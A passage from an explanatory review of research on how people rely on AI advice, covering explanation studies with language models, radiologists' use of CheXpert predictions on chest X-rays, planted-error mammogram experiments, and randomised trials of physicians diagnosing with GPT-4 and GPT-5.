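The older pattern mostly holds for large language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. Two features helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, as explanations were supposed to do. The cost-of-checking account would predict this, since a source gives people something to check. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language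 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few participants in studies of this kind actively inspected the evidence behind the links.

People are also poor at noticing bad reasoning when they accept its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read step-by-step reasoning that sometimes contained planted errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors. This is also a correlation, and people may have trusted the reasoning more because they missed its errors.

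Earlier experiments summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) show that explanations can raise reliance on language models, while expressions of uncertainty can lower it. According to a review of this research in *PaperTrail* (2026), marking the uncertain words in an answer reduces over-reliance, but it often takes people more time and does not reliably help them rely on the right answers.

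The clearest exception to the pattern comes from LSAT questions, the task on which explanations had failed in Bansal's experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of help:

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right (%) | Right when the AI was wrong (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
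| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Seeing probabilities made people less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy barely changed. The language model's explanations improved accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The figures in each row imply that the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions. People who saw these explanations therefore beat the AI alone by more than 12 percentage points, while people who saw only its predictions fell more than 11 points short of it. For synergy, people with the explanations would also have to beat unaided people on the same questions.

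One possible reason for the success is that people can check a written argument about a logic puzzle against the puzzle itself, much as they can check a path through a maze. This can't be the only reason, because Bansal's LSAT explanations were also written arguments, though no more than two sentences long. The best kind of help also differs between tasks, as the paper's subtitle indicates, so the result may not carry over to questions that people can't settle by reasoning alone.

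Most of this research tests language models on narrow tasks. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, observe that the few experiments on how people rely on these models had asked them to judge whether factual statements were true or false. A chatbot's answer to an ordinary question may be only partly right, in which case it would be wrong to accept or reject all of it.

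*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a more open-ended task, drawing diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched a generative AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

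As expected, people thus bid less after more failures, but only 6 cents less. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions, so some may have bid low because they doubted themselves. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference was not statistically significant.

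## Radiologists reading X-rays with AI predictions

Most of the experiments on explanations tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks. Radiologists interpret medical images for a living and often have information about a patient that an AI system lacks. If people can improve on the decisions of an accurate AI system, radiology is a likely place to see it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five professional societies, describes the hope that radiologists and AI will catch each other's mistakes but notes that recent studies cast doubt on this.

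### The chest X-ray experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI assistance with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists assessed past patients from a set of 324 at Stanford University's health system. For each patient, they gave the probability of various findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

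Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system was CheXpert, which its developers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each finding. The researchers told the radiologists this and showed them 50 example predictions beforehand.

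Of the 227 radiologists, 159 read 15 different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last two designs show how the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed.

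Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients they already suspect are ill. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient from the X-ray and history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50 per cent, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the specialists.

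### No gain on average

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who has a finding above a randomly chosen patient who does not, and the AI scored 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided readings scored 0.88, so by the test that Steyvers and Kumar propose, the radiologists' readings added information that the AI's predictions lacked.

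The estimated averages in the four conditions were:

| What radiologists saw | Average error (percentage points) | Average distance from the AI's prediction (percentage points) | Time per patient (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 22.6 | 21.2 | 154 |
| X-ray and AI | 22.9 | 17.2 | 160 |
| X-ray and history | 21.7 | 21.1 | 162 |
| X-ray, AI and history | 22.1 | 17.3 | 167 |

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own assessments moved almost a fifth closer to them, but became no more accurate and took about 4 per cent longer. The predictions therefore brought no augmentation gain, let alone synergy, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average improvement of much more than half a percentage point. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced radiologists' error by about 4 per cent, so they could use extra information when it came in a familiar form. Offering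 some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Whether the AI outperforms the radiologists depends partly on who decides the right answer. When the researchers used the other participants' average assessments as the standard, the AI ranked slightly below the middle of the group, though a standard set by their peers probably favours the participants. The finding that AI brought no worthwhile gain depends less on the choice of standard. Across the alternative standards, the estimated effect of AI on radiologists who saw only the X-ray ranged from reducing error by 0.6 points to increasing it by 1.9.

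*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis on a type of three-dimensional breast X-ray, similarly found that AI assistance did not significantly improve any measure of performance for junior radiologists, senior radiologists or both groups combined.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the gains and losses from using AI cancelled out on average. Radiologists did better with AI when its prediction was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. AI also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. A radiologist who correctly combined their own judgment with the AI's prediction would not do worse with AI across a whole range of predictions, because they could ignore any prediction that added nothing.

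### Too little weight on the AI

To find out what radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared their assessments with *Bayesian updating*, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. The method is easiest to follow in odds. A 75 per cent probability that a finding is present is odds of 3 to 1. If new evidence is twice as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent, the odds double to 6 to 1.

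Their model of a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Correct updating requires that b and d both equal 1 and that the strength be measured *given what the radiologist already knows*. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8, and odds of 10 to 1 from the radiologist's own reading counted as about 7.6 to 1.

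Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found it in a separate experiment on AI recommendations. The size of the effect in radiologists is less certain than the estimates suggest. After adjusting the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often findings were present, Agarwal and colleagues estimated weights of 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. By these weights, radiologists relied too little on both sources but hardly favoured their own reading.

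Underweighting the AI's predictions can't explain why they made some assessments worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist who underweights the predictions but gives their own reading full weight never makes a worse decision with AI than without it. Such a radiologist adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The second mistake does explain the harm. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues call this *signal dependence neglect*.

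Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the X-ray. A shadow on the X-ray is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If a radiologist sees a shadow, the odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent.

The AI uses the same shadow plus a fine texture that radiologists can't see. Among 150 patients with a shadow, 60 have pneumonia, and the AI divides the 150 into two groups:

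| AI's prediction | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without | Radiologist alone | Correct combination | Treating the AI as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 | 72 | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 67% | 36 | 18 | 40% | 67% | 92% |

The AI's predictions are exactly right for each group, so the radiologist should adopt them. For a patient in the first row, the AI predicts 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, which is three times the odds of 1 to 9 for an average patient. The radiologist has seen the shadow and puts the odds at 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. If they treat the AI's prediction as new evidence, they multiply those odds by three and get 18 to 9, or 67 per cent. But the AI's threefold increase already includes the sixfold increase from the shadow. The only new information is the texture, which halves the odds, so the radiologist should lower their probability to 25 per cent.

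Now suppose that the radiologist treats anyone who is more likely than not to have pneumonia:

- Working alone, the radiologist treats nobody and misses all 60 patients with pneumonia.
- The AI alone would treat the 54 patients in the second row, which means 18 unnecessary treatments and 24 missed patients, or 42 mistakes.
- The radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent treats all 150, making 90 mistakes.

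The prediction is informative and the AI is better than the radiologist, yet the radiologist does worse with the prediction than either would alone.

Underweighting the AI reduces the effect of this mistake. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, the probability in the first row rises to only 47 per cent, and the radiologist treats the right group. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their decisions worse if they aren't also taught to allow for shared evidence.

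The radiologists made the same error in their actual assessments. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, their average probability rose after they saw it, although correct updating would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues compared three models, and the one in which radiologists ignored the overlap fitted best by a wide margin. It was also the only one that reproduced the harm.

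The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by what ignoring the overlap should do to them:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments (%) | Observed change in error with AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than it should go | 25.1 | −9.5 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5 | +4.2 |

A large gain on a quarter of the assessments was thus cancelled by smaller losses on the rest.

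Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which counts against the explanation that they were merely reluctant to rule anything out, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. The evidence for the second mistake is still indirect. Nobody can observe what a radiologist took from an image, so the researchers had to infer it from the probabilities the radiologist gave without AI.

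*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out the effects of this mistake for different amounts of overlap, assuming that people ignore the overlap completely. If the AI and the person mostly use different information, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and only a fairly capable one helps. With large overlap, assistance is never the best option, and the person does better alone until the AI is good enough to take over. In all three cases, AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better.

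CheXpert could not use the patient's history, so radiologists had information it lacked. A newer system that also uses the notes and laboratory results would probably be more accurate, but its predictions would overlap more with what the radiologist knows.

### Who should read which X-ray

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues asked which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with AI. Their rule uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the option with the lowest total cost of mistakes and radiologists' time, with that time priced at $10 per patient.

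They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and seeing its prediction made them less accurate.

The best split of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing a finding. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided, the best allocation would reduce the cost of mistakes and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. If radiologists combined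 the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

The researchers calculated this allocation from the experimental data and did not try it out. It handles one finding at a time, whereas a patient's X-ray may show several. If the AI is confident about the lungs but unsure about the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image, so the real saving in time could be smaller. Radiologists might also change their behaviour once they realised that they received only the cases on which the AI was unsure. (A later section covers screening programmes that have tried sorting cases with AI.)

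### Differences between radiologists

In the experiment, 48 per cent of radiologists improved with AI. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could give AI only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify them in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. On a 100-point scale, AI increased one radiologist's average error by 1.3 points and reduced another's by 1.4. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

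Radiologists' years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict, separately or together, who would benefit from AI predictions. Their accuracy without AI did not either, which is more surprising because less accurate radiologists would seem to have more to gain from an accurate AI.

Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, to avoid *regression to the mean*. If a radiologist happens to do badly on 30 unaided cases, they look weak, and their later results with AI look like an improvement even if the AI did nothing. Using the same patients for both measurements produced a strong but false relationship between lower skill and larger gains from AI. With separate patients, the relationship was still positive but not statistically significant, so weaker radiologists may gain a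 little more.

The smaller study *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024) did find the largest gains among radiologists with little experience, but the rise in overall accuracy, from 75.4 to 78.3 per cent, was not significant.

In Yu's data, radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 meta-analysis, similarly found that junior clinicians performed worse than senior clinicians when both used AI, after allowing for the type of scan.

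Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI, so such beliefs may help predict who benefits. This would make sense if radiologists' main difficulty is knowing when to trust their own judgment. For now, Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals test each radiologist with and without AI on a realistic set of cases before deciding whether that radiologist should use it.

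The AI's accuracy on a case mattered much more than anything about the radiologist. Predictions within 20 points of the truth reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. Predictions wrong by more than 80 points increased it by 16.8 points, though this figure comes from only 371 assessments. Overestimates usually did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

### Mammograms with planted errors

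Large AI errors were rare in Yu's data, but other researchers have introduced them deliberately. The best-known example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

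| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct ratings when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

If these rates apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 per cent of them correctly and the very experienced about 71 per cent. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time, so only the very experienced group did as well as someone who copied every suggestion would have.

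The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done unaided. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the unchanged share among very experienced readers is weak evidence that false suggestions don't affect them.

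More experienced radiologists deferred less to the AI in both studies, although in Yu's study experience didn't predict who benefited from it. Both findings can be true because an experienced radiologist may reject more of the AI's wrong predictions but also more of its right ones, which would leave the overall benefit much the same.

### Underweighting and deference

In the same experiment, radiologists gave AI too little weight and also followed it into obvious mistakes. Agarwal's estimate of underweighting and Yu's finding about large AI errors come from largely the same readings.

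The weight radiologists give the AI is an average over all cases, whereas planted errors test only the cases in which the AI is wrong. Even someone who used the AI perfectly would sometimes make a mistake by following it, because they can't know which of its predictions are wrong. Being misled therefore doesn't prove that a radiologist gives the AI too much weight overall.

Underweighting the AI's prediction also affects confident and unsure radiologists differently. Suppose a finding is present in 15 per cent of patients and the AI wrongly puts its probability at 90 per cent. With Agarwal's estimated weights, a radiologist who would have said 10 per cent alone says 29 per cent with the AI, and still thinks the finding is probably absent. A radiologist who would have said 40 per cent alone says 66 per cent with the AI, and so defers to it and concludes that the finding is probably present.

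That arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain the mammogram experiment, where even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Several differences between the experiments could explain why Dratsch's radiologists deferred more than Agarwal's. They had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and they weren't warned that almost a third of the rest would be wrong. They also received a single rating, which is easy to adopt as is, while Agarwal's radiologists received a list of probabilities. No experiment has varied these features one at a time with the same radiologists, so it isn't clear which matters most.

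People also defer to wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried.

Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment needed to adjust their trust in the AI from case to case, rather than trust it more or less overall. They needed to rely on it more when it was confident that a finding was absent, and to stop raising their estimates when its prediction only repeated what they had already seen in the image.

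## Doctors and members of the public using chatbots for diagnosis

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment received a prediction for each image without asking for it. A doctor who consults a chatbot has to decide what to type, how much of the case to include and whether to ask a follow-up question. Chatbots also do more of the diagnostic work than CheXpert did, since they can propose a diagnosis and give the reasons for and against it.

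### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, improved physicians' diagnoses. The researchers recruited 50 US physicians in general specialties, about half of them still in training, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases, known as *vignettes*. They randomly assigned half of the physicians to use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources.

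The vignettes described real patients and gave the history, examination and test results available at the first evaluation. They came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers also replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to "purple, red, lacy rash".

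For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored every part. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) later reused this scheme, which has a maximum of 19 points, in *From Tool to Teammate*. Up to 15 points are for naming plausible diagnoses and setting out the evidence, and only 4 are for the final diagnosis and next steps.

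Physicians had a median score of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent. Physicians with GPT-4 were also more likely to reach a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

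The researchers recovered transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had used the chatbot.

### What the 92 per cent measures

In this trial, "AI alone" meant GPT-4 with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts, using published advice on prompting. A physician on the research team entered each complete vignette with the questions and did not edit the answers. The participants had no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 had used a language model less than once a month or never. GPT-4 therefore achieved its 92 per cent with an expert's instructions, and a participant who typed a short question and copied the reply might have scored much lower.

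The physicians using GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-4 alone because their prompts produced worse answers or because they made poor use of good ones. Goh and colleagues could have separated these explanations by grading GPT-4's answers to the physicians' prompts, but they did not report doing so. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which also include physicians fixing on their first idea and dismissing suggestions that contradicted it.

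The scoring probably widened the gap too. Most points were for writing out evidence, which a language model does in seconds. Physicians spent about nine minutes on a case and may have known more than they wrote down. The score for GPT-4 alone also comes from only 18 answers (three runs of six cases), and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians without AI runs from 2 to 30 points.

Ordinary access to GPT-4 did help in a similar trial that began at almost the same time. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing the patients in five vignettes. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time. But if physicians with the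 same chatbot improved on a related task, a lack of prompting skill can't fully explain the diagnostic result.

### What patients tell a chatbot

This task is harder for members of the public than for the physicians in Goh's trial, who had a case summary that contained the relevant facts. A patient has to work out which facts are relevant.

In a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues at Oxford had members of the public use chatbots to judge medical scenarios. They compared these participants with the models alone and with a control group. The three-way comparison matters because information can be lost in the conversation even when the model is accurate.

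Suppose a chatbot names the right condition in 90 of 100 cases when given a full description. In 30 of those 90 cases, the user leaves out an essential symptom and the chatbot doesn't ask about it, so it gives a wrong answer. In the other 60, it lists several possibilities and the user picks the right one two times in three. Together, the user and the chatbot get 40 cases right, compared with 90 for the chatbot alone. Whether 40 is an augmentation gain depends on how many the control group gets right.

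The two losses also need different remedies. A chatbot that asked more questions would reduce the first loss, but users would still have to recognise the right answer in the list. Only the second loss is a failure to tell right advice from wrong, because in the first the user never receives the right advice.

### A chatbot that compares two opinions

Everett and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Goh's, tried to fix the prompting problem by building the instructions into the chatbot. They gave a customised version of GPT-4 to 70 physicians and used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh. A member of the research team showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case. The chatbot produced its own assessment, then a table comparing it with the physician's, with criticisms of both.

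Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, while another 43 answered first and could revise after seeing it. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reports average scores of 85 per cent for the group that saw the AI's assessment first, 82 per cent for the group that saw it second and 75 per cent without AI. AI alone averaged 87 per cent in the main analysis, although the abstract gives 90. Both groups averaged less than the AI, but the differences were not significant.

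The augmentation gain is less certain than it looks, because the trial had no separate control group. The 75 per cent baseline is the average score for physicians' first answers, which they gave knowing that they would see the AI's assessment and could then revise. Some of their improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. However, physicians without AI in Goh's trial scored almost the same on these vignettes, so the baseline doesn't seem unusually low.

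Everett and colleagues attribute the better result to the collaborative design, noting that AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but their participants also had more practice with AI. About 39 per cent used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16 per cent of Goh's participants a year earlier.

When physicians revised their answers, they mostly improved them. The part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12 cases, by a total of 13 points.

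The chatbot was less independent than its designers intended, although they had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answer, but in only 3 per cent when it had not. A chatbot that copies the physician's diagnoses will tend to repeat the physician's mistakes, which leaves less room for synergy.

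Physicians may also take the AI's agreement as confirmation. Nearly all of them said that seeing its recommendations made them more confident. Radiologists made a similar mistake by counting the same evidence twice, but here the repeated evidence is the physician's own opinion. A system could avoid this by analysing the case before it receives the physician's answer and hiding its analysis until the physician has finished.

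### Right suggestions that doctors turn down

If prompting were the main obstacle, giving doctors the same ready-made answer would remove most of the shortfall. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, who assessed complex kidney cases and could name up to three diagnoses. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and could revise their answers.

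The doctors did much better with AI, but still fell well short of GPT-5:

| Trial | Measure | Without AI (%) | With AI (%) | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median score | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Average score | 75 | 82 | 87 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Average score | 75 | 85 | 87 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among the top three | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |

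In every row, the AI did better alone than people did with it. Vaccaro and colleagues report the same pattern on average across all fields.

The kidney doctors missed many chances to correct their mistakes. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of them (48 per cent). This is a high rate of under-reliance, especially as doctors could name three diagnoses and so could add GPT-5's suggestion while keeping their own favourite.

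Over-reliance was rare. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But GPT-5 also appears to have been right in some of those 69 cases, so the risk from a wrong suggestion is probably higher than 1 in 69. Being able to list three diagnoses also protects against this kind of mistake.

The doctors' and GPT-5's errors overlapped little enough to leave room for synergy, even allowing for imperfect selection. The published figures imply that the AI group gave roughly 270 responses. If the doctors had kept all 69 right answers and accepted all 178 right suggestions, they would have been right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-5 alone. By Steyvers and Kumar's distinction, they fell short because they combined the answers poorly.

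The same trial gives a reason to be wary of before-and-after comparisons like Everett's. The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the group without AI. The difference may be chance, or the doctors may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Either way, the AI group's gain of 20 points over the control group is more trustworthy than its gain of 32 points over its own first answers.

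Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that training could help doctors recognise good suggestions. They cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent without it, a much larger gain than in Goh's trial. But the trial's preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, describes all 60 participants as trained, so the trial shows that a language model helped trained physicians but not how much of the gain was due to the training. These physicians also had more room to improve, because they scored lower without AI than those in Goh's trial.

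Researchers have also planted errors in language models' advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. *Trust or Verify?* is the protocol for one such trial, with 50 participants. The stated aim of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is to find out whether physicians who see erroneous recommendations do worse than those who see error-free ones, when both groups can ignore the AI.

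Physicians given wrong advice may do worse than those given right advice both because the wrong advice misleads them and because they miss the benefit of right advice. Suppose physicians score 70 unaided, 85 with right advice and 70 with wrong advice. The two groups given advice differ by 15 points even though wrong advice did no harm compared with no AI. Measuring the harm requires a third group that works unaided.

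### The pooled clinical evidence

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 for studies comparing clinicians with and without language models. Only ten peer-reviewed studies qualified, and the pooled results for each outcome come from two or three of them.

Clinicians' diagnostic and management scores were 4.9 percentage points higher with AI on average, a statistically significant difference. But the *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. For accuracy, clinicians with AI were right about 1.6 times as often, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 33 times. That interval is wide enough to include AI making clinicians almost always wrong, so we can conclude practically nothing about accuracy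 from the estimate. The studies showed no overall time savings.

Clinicians wrote better documentation with AI, but factual errors remained common, at about 26 to 36 per cent. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians using AI did not consistently outperform it. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, which seems right.

HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on a health-information forum, describes a larger and broader analysis of medical AI that used data from 52 clinical studies. The analysis reportedly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that synergy is rare. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Clinicians also benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Everett's result points in the same direction, but the 3-point difference between the two groups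 was not statistically significant.

### Written cases and real patients

Many doctors object that vignettes favour the model because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and left out most of what turned out not to matter. In a real consultation, the doctor has to do all of this, often with a patient who describes the problem badly. Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues accept that vignettes do not test these skills. Goh and colleagues also say that their result does not justify letting a model diagnose patients without a physician.

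Good evidence supports the objection. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary of the review, models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. But many of those studies tested older models, and the models' advantage isn't confined to vignettes. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites work by Brodeur and colleagues in which a newer reasoning model beat physicians on several tests, including one using real emergency department cases.

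*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, offers a narrower defence of vignettes. It concedes that they don't reflect the breadth or depth of practice, but compares them to licensing exams, which also isolate complex reasoning. That is a reasonable case for using them to study how doctors respond to advice. The gap between vignettes and practice matters most for the scores for AI alone, since a model without a clinician would have to gather the facts itself. It does less to explain why kidney specialists rejected half of the correct suggestions on cases where they and GPT-5 had the same information.

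Vignettes may also exaggerate how much AI assistance improves decisions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with real patients at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received the model's feedback and could revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics then examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions.

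The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read a selection of the notes preferred the revised plans. But Abaluck and colleagues report that the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The revised plans avoided some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested.

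The health workers also showed little ability to pick out good advice, following recommendations that matched the physicians' decisions only slightly more often than those that didn't. Unlike the kidney doctors, they made many changes, but the changes brought their plans only slightly closer to the physicians'.

A larger trial in Kenya, which randomised facilities, also found that better notes did not lead to clearly better outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that in 2,000 reviewed visits, clinical officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same increase for an appropriate treatment plan. According to ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026), which covers the results from all 16 facilities, the difference in treatment failure within 14 days was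 not statistically significant, and reviewers found no sign that the tool had harmed patients.

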